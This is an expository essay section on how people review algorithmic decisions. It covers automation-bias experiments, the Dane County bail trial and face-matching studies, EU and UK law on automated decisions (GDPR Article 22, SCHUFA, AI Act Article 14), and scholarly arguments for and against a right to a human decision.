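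Most of the money would go to confirming correct decisions. If the software is right 97.6% of the time, reviewers would read 98 million posts to find about 2.4 million mistakes, at roughly €20 per mistake. Reading every complaint would cost about €1 for each decision that TikTok now reverses. Reviewing posts before removal would also leave harmful ones online while they waited for review, and would expose far more workers to them.

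The usual compromise is for a person to review a decision only when a user complains, because users then do much of the work of picking out which decisions need review. This misses people who never complain, and it fails when no person reads the complaint. The number of complaints is a poor excuse for not reading them, since even spending three minutes on each one would occupy fewer than a quarter of TikTok's current moderators.

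An accusation of child exploitation justifies more human review than the usual compromise provides. Meta could suspend a suspicious account at once to protect children, then have a person examine the evidence before closing it permanently. Spending ten minutes on each of the 635,000 accounts it reported in July 2025 would take about 106,000 hours, or a year's work for around 60 people.

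## Experiments on whether reviewers catch the machine's errors

When a reviewer examines the evidence before Meta closes an account, the account's owner benefits only if the reviewer notices when the software is wrong. Real cases rarely show how often reviewers catch errors, because nobody knows which outputs were mistakes. In most experiments, the researchers know the right answers and can count how many errors people catch.

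### Cadets, volunteers and pathologists

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) tested 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point, who had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds the cadets then received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst and could change their answer. About half of the advice was wrong. The paper compared the cadets with 702 members of the public, all university educated and aged 25 or under, who had done the same task in 2022.

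In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to settle the question, cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. These appear to be percentages of all the easier rounds with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. If so, cadets followed about 8% of the wrong advice and the public about 18%. Both groups were also counted as rejecting correct advice in about 45% of trials, but that figure may include many people who already had the right answer, because the paper counts people as following advice only if they switched to it.

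Kahn and colleagues think military training may explain the difference between the groups, but skill at the task seems at least as likely. In practice rounds the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the public only 52%, which is close to chance, and someone who is guessing has little reason to reject advice. The cadets also took part three years after the public, when AI was more familiar.

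Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they heard that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of the time, compared with 4.6%). The public hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers. Both kinds of adviser were wrong equally often in the experiment, so the distinction was useless there, but it would be sensible to make it with real systems.

Rejecting a machine's correct output can be as dangerous as accepting an error. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified it as a civilian aircraft, but the crew dismissed the identification.

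Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tested whether warnings about an AI's bias make people fairer. Each of 48 non-experts made parole decisions alone, with an AI's recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a chart of the AI's possible ethnic bias. The researchers adapted Florida court data so that each criminal history appeared equally often for men and women and for black and white prisoners. Participants showed significantly less sex and ethnic bias when they saw the charts than when they decided alone.

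Recommendations with charts did only marginally better than recommendations without them, so the recommendations themselves, which the researchers had deliberately balanced, may have produced much of the improvement. The bias shown in the charts came from a random number generator. The study therefore doesn't show whether people can recognise a recommendation that really is biased.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), even trained pathology experts shifted their judgements towards an AI's advice, and they relied on it more under time pressure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggested labels. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort or when they had a more favourable view of AI. Requiring written reasons only from reviewers who disagree with the machine would probably also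 discourage overrides, because it adds effort to disagreeing.

### The bail trial in Dane County

After an arrest in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides whether to require cash bail or accept a signature bond, which releases the person without a deposit. A tool called the Public Safety Assessment scores the risk that the person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. It uses age and criminal history but not race or sex. A formula turns the scores into a recommendation.

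Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, report a trial that randomised whether the judge saw the tool's output. They analysed 1,891 first arrests from an interim set covering about 40% of the trial's cases. The table uses counts from an earlier version of the paper (Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2024). The table's first column compares the judges' decisions with recommendations they never saw.

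| | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge was more lenient | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge was harsher | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Judges who saw the score still departed from it in about a quarter of cases, so they were not simply approving the recommendations. Spanish officers, by contrast, reportedly change only 5% of VioGén scores.

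But the score did not make the judges measurably more accurate. The researchers counted two kinds of mistake: requiring cash bail from someone who would not have committed a new crime if released on a signature bond, and giving a signature bond to someone who went on to commit a new crime. Neither became significantly more or less common. The judges also did not become clearly better at choosing which recommendations to reject.

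Following the score alone would have led to worse decisions than the judges made, with more unnecessary cash bail, particularly for non-white people, and no significant reduction in new crimes after release. The researchers gave the same facts to Llama 3, a language model from 2024, and its decisions were also harsher than the judges', though this is weak evidence about current models.

Whether the judges were better overall depends on how bad each mistake is. For new crimes of any kind, the results favour the judges over the score if an unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a crime. For violent crimes, the threshold is 0.35, so the trial gives no clear answer for someone who considers a violent crime more than about three times as bad as an unnecessary cash bail. The results did not favour the score at any of the weights the researchers tested.

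### Counting mistakes that nobody can see

Someone in jail cannot commit a crime outside, so nobody can observe whether detaining them was necessary. Similarly, the Dane County researchers could not see how people on cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. If they had looked only at people with signature bonds, a judge who demanded cash from everyone would have appeared to make no mistakes.

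Random assignment solves much of this problem. Suppose that there are 1,000 arrests in each group, with these invented results.

| | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, no new crime | 525 | 550 |
| Signature bond, new crime | 175 | 170 |
| Cash bail | 300 | 280 |

Because the cases were divided at random, both groups should contain about the same number of people, *N*, who would commit no crime on a signature bond. Judges unnecessarily imposed cash bail on *N* − 525 of them without the score and *N* − 550 with it, so the score prevented 25 unnecessary cash bails, whatever *N* is. It also prevented five releases that would have led to a crime, so judges made 30 fewer mistakes. This assumes that the score affects people's behaviour only through the judge's decision, which might not hold if judges told people their scores.

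This method cannot give an exact result for the score alone, because no group in the trial had bail set only by the score. When the judge required cash but the score would have allowed a signature bond, the trial could not show whether the person would have committed a crime on a signature bond. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore calculated a range, from none of these people committing a crime to all of them doing so. Across the whole range, following the score alone would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judges imposed.

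Other researchers compare lenient judges with strict ones. If cases are assigned at random, the behaviour of people released by lenient judges suggests how similar people jailed by strict judges would have behaved if released. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) describe a 2018 study of this kind by Kleinberg and colleagues in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on judges and risk scores. The researchers simulated a more advanced algorithm and estimated that following it could cut crime by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%. Judges had often released high-risk people because their current charge was minor.

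That study relied on a simulation, but it is a reason not to generalise from Dane County to every algorithm, since a judge may improve on a simple score and still do worse than a better score.

### Professionals who knew that the AI could discriminate

Reviewers may also notice a problem and go along with it. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, report an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each chose whom to hire or lend to in 12 pairs of applicants. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and played a game that tested whether they repaid money.

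About a third of the professionals decided without AI. Another third had a "fair" AI that ignored sex and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the other two groups which AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed both AIs to the same extent. Neither had much influence, since even a two-point advantage in the AI's overall grade raised an applicant's chance of selection to only about 55%. The AIs still affected gender bias. Professionals working alone favoured women, those with the fair AI treated men and women about equally, and those with the generic AI favoured men. The fair AI did not remove bias based on nationality.

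The warning failed, but the professionals had a financial reason to ignore it. They earned more if their chosen applicant performed well, and the generic AI predicted performance more accurately than the fair AI (over 91% compared with under 85%). In follow-up interviews with 13 of them, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override an AI.

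The EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports this for reviewers whose pay depends on performance and who have no instruction to put fairness first. It doesn't show what would happen if a bank told its staff to reject discriminatory advice and paid them for doing so.

People may also follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), whose research Gaudeul and colleagues build on, call this "selective adherence". In their Dutch experiments, an earlier group of participants showed this tendency but civil servants did not. The civil servants took part soon after a national scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits, which may have made them more careful.

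The Joint Research Centre's results also give little support to the idea that prejudice changes how people use advice. Professionals who preferred men chose men more often, but this preference had about the same effect with either AI as without one. Someone who prefers men will agree more often with an AI that favours men, even if they never look at its advice.

### Face matching after the machine's verdict

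In face matching, a machine's decision can change how similar two faces seem to people. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked 376 volunteers to rate the similarity of pairs of faces. Some saw an earlier decision on whether the two faces belonged to the same person, which supposedly came from either a computer or a human. This decision shifted the volunteers' ratings, and its effect did not depend on the supposed source.

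Automation bias is only part of the problem, because a second officer who knows a colleague's conclusion may be swayed as easily as one who knows the software's. Detroit's three sign-offs would have added less protection than they seemed to if each reviewer knew what the others had decided.

Telling people to ignore an algorithm's labels may not help. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* describes an early experiment with a made-up algorithm that was right in 60% of trials, wrong in 20% and undecided in the rest. Participants were more accurate when the label was correct and less accurate when it was wrong, even though the researchers had told them to disregard the labels.

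Participants in the time pressure study relied more on the machine when they had to hurry. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022) found that the machine's decision also had more influence when the people in the pictures wore masks. A blurred CCTV image might have a similar effect, since it also gives the reviewer less information.

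These experiments do not show that police should hide the software's output altogether. In another experiment, which used scores from a real face recognition system, assistance made people more accurate overall. Trained examiners might also resist a wrong verdict better than volunteers do. The timing of the verdict may matter too. Participants at West Point had to commit to an answer before seeing any advice, which could be one reason they seldom switched.

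### Call screeners who resisted wrong scores

The main evidence that reviewers can catch a machine's errors in real work comes from a child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. A software fault caused the system to display some wrong scores, and De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova compared these with the correct ones in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

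The staff had information that the volunteers in the face-matching experiments lacked. They knew what the caller had reported, whereas the score came from administrative records. If the fault produced a low score for a child whom the caller had just described as injured, the staff could see the conflict. Officers who fill in VioGén's form have less of this advantage, because the score is already based on most of the woman's answers to their questions.

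Errors caused by faulty data may be easier to notice than poor predictions from accurate data. The researchers did not choose which families received wrong scores, so the study was not a controlled trial. Staff who are less likely to follow wrong scores may still follow many of them.

Information beyond an algorithm's score helps only reviewers who use it well. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe research by Angelova and colleagues on 62 judges, some of whom made better bail decisions than an algorithm. All the judges could look beyond the score, but only those who did better than the algorithm seem to have picked out the facts that mattered. They were less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. Those who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although this did little to predict misconduct.

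Green (2022) examined 41 policies in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* and concluded that people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies require. The face-matching experiments support this conclusion. But it is too broad to fit the hotline staff or the judges in Dane County, who imposed less unnecessary cash bail than they would have by following the score. Green proposes that agencies show evidence that their form of human review works before they adopt an algorithm. The mixed results strengthen the case for this, because success at a hotline is weak evidence that police officers can spot a false face match.

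### When a person and a machine together beat both

*Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* explains that for a person and a machine to succeed as a pair, the person must correct the machine's errors but defer to it when their own answer is wrong. This is possible only if the two make different errors and the person can tell which answer to trust.

Suppose a machine and a person answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions. The machine gets 10 wrong and the person 20. The table gives every error equal weight and shows what happens if their errors fall mostly on different questions, and if they fall mostly on the same ones.

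| | Mostly different errors | Mostly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 2 | 9 |
| Only the machine wrong | 8 | 1 |
| Only the person wrong | 18 | 11 |
| Total disagreements | 26 | 12 |
| Final errors if the person always defers | 10 | 10 |
| Final errors if the person settles half the disagreements correctly | 15 | 15 |
| Final errors if the person settles 80% correctly | About 7 | About 11 |
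| Final errors if the person settles all of them correctly | 2 | 9 |

To beat the machine, the person must settle more than 69% of the disagreements correctly when the person and the machine make different errors (first column), and more than 92% when they share most of their errors (second column). A person who settles 80% correctly therefore improves on the machine in the first case but does worse than it in the second. Skill at settling disagreements doesn't help with questions that both got wrong, because the person has no reason to look at them again.

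An officer who compares the same two photographs as the facial recognition software is likely to share many of its errors, especially with lookalikes. An officer who checks whether the suspect was in the city that day will make different errors. If that check contradicts the software's match, the officer also has a good reason to trust the check, since a work record that places the suspect elsewhere is stronger evidence than a resemblance.

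A more accurate machine makes the reviewer's job harder. If the machine gets one question in 100 wrong and the person gets 20 others wrong, they disagree on 21 questions and the machine is right on 20 of them. The person can beat the machine only by finding the one it got wrong and deferring on the other 20. People may also become less watchful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that participants made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

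## Is there a right to a human decision?

People may want a human to decide their case even when a machine makes few mistakes. European law only partly provides for this. It restricts decisions that software makes alone, but with wide exceptions. Courts are still working out how much a person must do before a decision no longer counts as automated.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A refused loan would usually count. The closure of an Instagram account might count for a shop owner who sells through it, but probably not for someone who rarely posts.

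GDPR.eu's *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* reproduces Article 22, which contains the right. Software may still decide alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. In these cases, the law guarantees review only after the decision has been made and the person complains.

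Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a lawyer's guide, links the rule to human dignity because the rule protects people from becoming "the mere object of a machine decision". That would explain why the right doesn't depend on the machine being wrong. But EU lawmakers can't have thought that every automated decision violates dignity, since they let a bank make one when a contract requires it.

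The word "solely" weakens the right further, since an organisation could avoid it by adding a person who approves everything. European data protection authorities have tried to prevent this with guidance that oversight must be more than a "token gesture" and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

### The separate rule for police

The GDPR mostly doesn't apply when police process data to deal with crime. Directive (EU) 2016/680 covers this processing, and each member state must write it into national law. Article 11 bans solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them, unless a law authorises the decision and provides safeguards, including at least the right to obtain human intervention.

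*Part Man, Part Machine, All Cop* (Adensamer and Klausner, 2021) concludes that software alone can never decide to search someone or check their identity. Article 11 seems weaker, because a national law could authorise such a decision and offer human intervention after the search is over. The directive does completely ban profiling that discriminates on the basis of sensitive data such as ethnic origin.

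### When a score is already a decision

In December 2023 the CJEU ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that gives lenders a score for how likely someone is to repay. A lender had refused a loan to a person with a poor score, and SCHUFA would not fully explain how it calculated the score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

In case C-634/21, the court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise applicants would be left without an explanation of the score, because the lender that made the decision couldn't explain it and the agency that could had officially decided nothing. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time.

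The judgment leaves open how strongly a score must influence a decision, and agreement rates alone cannot measure that influence. In Dane County, bail judges who never saw the risk score agreed with its recommendation almost as often as judges who did. Spanish police officers seldom change VioGén scores, but nobody has shown what they would decide without the scores.

A court might extend the ruling to police scores, since the police directive also restricts solely automated "decisions". But the argument from the gap would be weaker for VioGén, because the interior ministry both runs the system and oversees the officers who use it.

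### Britain's 2025 rewrite

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. For most significant decisions, organisations may now use software alone if they tell people about the decision and let them respond to it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

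The new test treats a decision as solely automated if it has no meaningful human involvement. Anyone applying the test must consider how far profiling produced the decision, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 22A*. Profiling means using software to evaluate someone's personal characteristics, for example to predict their behaviour. The test makes it harder to pass off an automated decision as a human one because someone approved it without properly reviewing it. But an organisation caught doing so would often only have to provide the safeguards, whereas the old rule might have prohibited the decision. Ministers can also use regulations to change what counts as meaningful involvement.

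Police may withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but a person must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. This reconsideration could help a suspect who can't complain about the decision because they don't know it exists.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act mainly regulates how companies build and sell AI systems. *Article 14*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it. These requirements don't give someone the system has misjudged a right to ask for a human decision.

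The AI Act's high-risk list covers many uses in policing, migration and the courts. It includes tools that assess a person's risk of becoming a crime victim, which is VioGén's purpose. Spain could argue, though, that VioGén isn't AI under the Act because it doesn't use machine learning. Content moderation is not on the list, so social media users have to rely on their complaint rights under the Digital Services Act.

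Article 14 is strictest about remote biometric identification, such as recognising strangers' faces on CCTV. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*. The Act's preamble, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, allows one of them to be the system's operator and suggests that automatic logs can be a sufficient record.

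A log showing that two people clicked "confirm" doesn't show whether the second already knew the first one's answer. Suppose each reviewer would accept 30% of false matches. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would accept only 9%, but if the second always copied the first, both would accept 30%. For two people who independently examine the same lookalike, the figure would probably be between 9% and 30%.

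The two-person rule doesn't apply to police, migration, border or asylum authorities where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. These authorities are among the most likely users of such systems, so the exception could remove much of the rule's benefit. They would still need such a law, and couldn't decide for themselves that a second reviewer was too expensive. The Act also forbids police from making a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on a remote biometric match.

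As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply. It was due to take effect in August, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it.

| High-risk system | When Article 14 applies |
|---|---|
| New systems for listed uses, including policing, borders and justice | From 2 December 2027 |
| New systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030, or sooner after a significant design change |
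| Other older systems | Only after a significant design change |

AI components of the EU's large border databases, including ETIAS, have until the end of 2030 to comply if they enter service before August 2027. Lawmakers justified the delay partly by the lack of technical standards. Only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the new dates are fixed, so they won't move automatically if the other standards are late.

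The German Green politician Sergey Lagodinsky told Soares (2026), in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, that the treatment of older systems is "a loophole" that encourages companies to market risky products before the deadline. The 2030 date limits this problem for police forces, but a private company's older system could stay outside Article 14 indefinitely.

### Why Green thinks these rules give false comfort

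Green sorted the 41 policies, which include 23 proposed or enacted laws, by what they demand of human oversight.

| Main demand | Documents | Green's main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict decisions made "solely" by software | 20 | A token human can avoid the restriction |
| Preserve human discretion | 14 | People often override the wrong outputs |
| Make human involvement "meaningful" | 7 | No document defines this precisely |

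The documents in the last group suggest that review is meaningful when the reviewer can disagree with the system, understands how it works and considers all relevant information. Green doubts that any of this reliably helps. In some experiments, explanations made people more willing to trust wrong recommendations, and training reduced automation bias without eliminating it. In an early London trial of live facial recognition, police thought matches were correct about three times as often as they really were.

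Green also cites evidence that American judges often detain people whose scores supported release. When judges in Dane County departed from the recommendation, however, they were mostly more lenient, so the direction of overrides varies from place to place.

Green fears that a promise of human review makes a bad system look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider a reoffending score called COMPAS when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green calls this reasoning circular, since a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences. A court could avoid the problem by saying when a score may properly change a sentence, but *Loomis* left that question largely unanswered.

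Human review can also shift blame. After Robert Williams's wrongful arrest, Detroit's police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work and said facial recognition had not failed. Green holds the chief and the technology companies more responsible, because they chose the system. The detectives still made a serious mistake by relying on the line-up, but that doesn't excuse the people who gave them the software without a policy or training.

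Green's alternative would require an agency to publish a written justification before using an algorithm for important decisions. The agency would first consider whether the use is so unjust that no level of accuracy could justify it. Green puts police facial recognition in that category. For other uses, the agency would assess how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is.

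Software could make most decisions that need little discretion if the algorithm is trustworthy. Only people should decide when a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy. In mixed cases people would decide by default, and the algorithm could assist them only if experiments showed that it improved their decisions. Developers would test it with volunteers and then with the staff who would use it, and the agency would keep monitoring it after launch.

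The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has required its city council to approve surveillance technology since 2018. A vote makes someone accountable for the choice of system, but a majority may approve surveillance that mainly affects a minority. Laboratory tests can't fully reproduce the workloads and targets that undermined human review in the Robodebt scheme, so monitoring after launch may matter more than approval.

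### A person who takes the blame

Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, calls a system quasi-automated if a person is there only to rubber-stamp its output. An organisation that uses such a system can avoid the rules on automated decisions and blame an employee when something goes wrong.

One of Wagner's examples is the driver of a partly self-driving car. Drivers need around 10 seconds to regain basic control and 30 to 40 seconds to regain adequate control, so they can do little about a collision two seconds away. Content moderators often have only a few seconds per post. Wagner also cites a Frontex figure that border guards have 12 seconds on average to decide whether a traveller is legitimate.

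He thought it highly unlikely that police would ignore a lead from passenger data, though he based this on conversations with knowledgeable people rather than a count. Later figures from the European Commission show that reviewers dropped about four in five matches before passing the rest to officers, so officers may still have followed nearly every lead they received.

Wagner proposes seven signs of quasi-automation:

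- The reviewer has little time.
- The reviewer lacks qualifications for the task.
- The reviewer carries heavy legal liability if the system fails.
- The reviewer gets little support, for example with disturbing material.
- The reviewer has to adapt to the system more than it fits the reviewer's needs.
- The reviewer can't see all the relevant information.
- The reviewer lacks the authority to change decisions, or rarely uses it.

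He wants the rules for full automation to cover quasi-automated systems too. *SCHUFA* and the UK's test both move in this direction. His list is useful because an inspector could check most of it without knowing which decisions were wrong. The inspector would need to know that to interpret how often reviewers disagree with the system, because an organisation that had to show regular disagreement with an accurate system could do so by reversing correct decisions.

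### What a person might owe another person

In *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops*, Reuben Binns (2020) defends human decisions on the grounds of individual justice, which means assessing each case on its own merits, without generalising from other cases. A system that learns from past cases has to generalise. More data may let it compare someone with a smaller and more similar group, but it still treats them as a member of that group. Binns therefore argues that only human judgement can serve individual justice.

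People generalise too. An officer who finds an explanation convincing is partly relying on earlier explanations that turned out to be true. But a person can also notice a fact that nobody planned for and decide it should count. This ability matters most when the decision requires weighing values, such as whether a cruel joke about a politician is acceptable. It matters less when deciding whether two photographs show the same man, because the answer doesn't depend on what he deserves. Binns acknowledges that individual justice can conflict with other kinds of fairness. If one official is moved by a story and another isn't, two people in the same position will get different results.

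In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argue for an individual right to challenge AI decisions. They model it on due process, the American constitutional principle that the government must follow fair procedures before it takes away someone's life, liberty or property. They want this right in addition to audits and other controls on whole systems, because good average results don't help a person whose case was decided wrongly.

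They also distinguish rights to contest by how precisely the law defines the procedure and whether it specifies what would make a challenge succeed. Article 22 is vague about both. The people Meta accused of child exploitation show why this matters. Many could appeal but didn't know which post they had to defend.

The argument from responsibility is that somebody should have to answer for a decision. Adensamer and Klausner warn of a "responsibility vacuum" when managers choose a system, programmers build it, others test it and a police officer acts on it. If the system discriminates, each of them can blame someone else. They argue that nobody's responsibility should exceed their power over the decision, so an officer who cannot check the system for discrimination should not take the blame for it. Adding a powerless reviewer doesn't solve this problem, but a senior official with authority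 over the system could answer for its decisions without personally deciding each case.

### One officer's bias and one system's bias

Adensamer and Klausner also contrast "retail bias", which affects one person's decisions, with "wholesale bias", which affects everyone a system judges. They imagine a caseworker who unconsciously favours people with asymmetrical eyebrows. The caseworker handles 12 cases a day, 250 days a year, so the bias affects 3,000 people a year. If software with the same bias guides all 300 caseworkers in an organisation, it affects up to 900,000 people a year. People might be able to avoid one unfair caseworker, but not a system that every office uses.

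This comparison is a little unfair to the software, because other caseworkers have biases too. Suppose that 5% of the 300 caseworkers share the eyebrow bias. Together they would handle 45,000 cases a year. If there were a 5% chance that the software had the bias, the expected number of cases exposed to it would also be 45,000 a year, but the actual number would be either zero or 900,000. If all 300 caseworkers had the bias, replacing the software with them would not protect anyone from it.

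Even when the expected numbers are equal, wholesale bias has distinctive dangers, because the same person may lose every time and a second opinion from another office will repeat the mistake. On the other hand, investigators can run thousands of test cases through one program and correct it everywhere at once, which is much harder to do with 300 people. The danger is therefore greatest when the organisation refuses to let anyone test the system.

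### Huq's case for a well-calibrated machine

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Aziz Huq (2020) considers arguments for such a right based on accuracy, people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, whether the state treats them as individuals, and harm to others. He concludes that none of them justifies a general right to a human decision. He proposes instead a right, enforceable in court, to "a well-calibrated machine decision", which he argues would better address most concerns about due process, privacy and discrimination.

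In statistics, a risk score is calibrated if, for example, about 20% of the people it rates at 20% risk go on to do what it predicts. Requiring only calibration would not be enough, because a score that gave everyone the average risk would be calibrated but useless, and calibration doesn't guarantee equal error rates between groups. A court would also have to decide which errors matter most.

Human decision-makers have serious faults too. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals who chose without AI favoured women over men. Green cites studies in which judges treated black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. People are also slow, and delay can cause harm, for example when images of child abuse stay online until a moderator sees them. A judge's stated reasons may not be the real ones, and nobody can have the judge decide the same case afresh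 with only the defendant's race changed.

But a machine isn't always better than a person. Adensamer and Klausner cite a 2018 study in which people with little or no criminal justice expertise predicted reoffending about as accurately and fairly as COMPAS. Huq's right to a well-calibrated system also helps people only if somebody can prove when a system isn't well calibrated. Women with VioGén scores can't do this while the ministry withholds the number of killings at each risk level. The right would need to include access to such figures, at least for a court or an independent auditor.

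### If the machine is more accurate

Some arguments for a human decision fail if the machine makes fewer or less serious mistakes than a person would, but others would hold even if the machine were nearly perfect.

| Argument | Does it depend on error rates? | What would satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| People catch the machine's mistakes | Yes | Whichever process causes less harm |
| One system spreads its bias everywhere | Mostly | Independent tests, or a different system for second opinions |
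| Individual justice | Only partly | A person with real discretion |
| Contestability | Only partly | A fair hearing, with power to change the result |
| Responsibility | No | A person who answers for the system |
| Dignity | No | Possibly only a human decision |

Suppose that, of 10,000 travellers who deserve permission to enter a country, officials would wrongly refuse 300 and software 100. A rule that officials must make every decision would then cause 200 more wrongful refusals. Someone who defends that rule on grounds of dignity has to explain why those 200 people should be refused entry, especially as many of them would presumably prefer the software.

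A right to review on complaint would be easier to defend. If half of the 100 wrongly refused travellers complained, and a reviewer recognised 80% of those mistakes, 60 travellers would still be wrongly refused. The reviewer would also hear from people whom the software had rightly refused, and might let some of them in. Whether the review was worthwhile would depend on how many of these people it let in and how dangerous they were.

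A system's average accuracy also isn't enough to settle a case when someone produces new evidence. Suppose that 99% of a system's face matches are correct, and a suspect has a record of being at work in another city at the time of the crime. If such a record is 1,000 times as likely to exist when the match is wrong as when it is right, the chance that the match is right falls from 99% to about 9%. The suspect needs a hearing from someone who can consider the record and act on it. Another AI system could in principle do this, so the right to contest a decision doesn't necessarily require a human. For now it often does, because police officers and judges hold the power to release suspects.

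The case for requiring a human decision before an act is strongest when a later hearing could not undo the harm, as when police shoot someone. Deciding whether to shoot also takes more than prediction, because police must judge whether force is necessary and whether something less harmful would work. If software made these judgements better than officers do, requiring an officer's judgement could lead to more deaths, and anyone who still supported the requirement would have to defend it on grounds of responsibility or dignity.

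The argument from dignity is the hardest to assess. Green cites research in which people found it dehumanising to have an algorithm evaluate them. That feeling deserves some weight, but it may fade as people get used to such systems, and a hostile official can be dehumanising too. A government could let people choose between an algorithm and an official after telling them the error rates of each. This might work for parking permits, but at a border check, a smuggler who expected the software to catch them would ask for the official.

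## Forms of human review and the failures each can prevent

An organisation that promises human review has to choose what form it takes, even where nobody has a legal right to a human decision, and the best form depends on where the process is likely to go wrong. A second reviewer would not have helped Taki Allen, because three people had already rejected the alert about him, and a right of appeal comes too late for a woman whose risk score was too low.

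### The seven cases side by side

| Case and right affected | Machine output | Who reviews, and when | Time and information | Does the review bind? | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VioGén in Spain (life) | Risk score | The officer who filled in the form, before police set the level of protection | Up to 72 hours; mostly the woman's answers | Officers can raise the score but not lower it | Low scores stood for women who were in danger |
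| School gun alert in Maryland (life, liberty) | Possible gun in a camera image | Omnilert staff, then two school officials and a police sergeant, before any call for police | About two minutes; the image | No, other recipients could still call the police | The principal missed the cancellation |
| Police face searches (liberty) | List of similar faces | An operator and a detective, before an arrest | Days or weeks; often just two photographs | Yes, a detective can drop the lead | Reviewers accepted lookalikes |
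| Face scans on the street (movement) | Match with a watchlist or a name | The officer on the spot, before or during a stop | Moments; two images and the person's documents | London officers can walk away; ICE reportedly trusts a match over a birth certificate | Officers stopped Shaun Thompson for 30 minutes despite their doubts |
| EU passenger matches (movement) | Match with a database or preset criteria | Passenger unit staff, before police get the match | Usually a day or more; the booking, often without a date of birth | Yes, a dropped match goes no further | Nobody knows how many matches the staff judged correctly |
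| Platforms in 2020 (expression) | Prediction that a post breaks a rule | Moderators, before or after removal | Often seconds; the post and its context | Yes | Many moderators could not work, and wrongful removals rose |
| Complaints in the EU (expression) | Removed post or closed account | Platform staff, then an outside body, after a complaint | 65 days on average at one outside body, often without the post | The platform's own review does, the outside body's does not | Users could not find out what they had done wrong |

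The reviewers in Maryland judged the image correctly but had no control over what happened next. Detectives who accepted a lookalike did have that control, but they had often looked only at the two faces the software had already compared. YouTube's main problem in 2020 was that too few reviewers were working.

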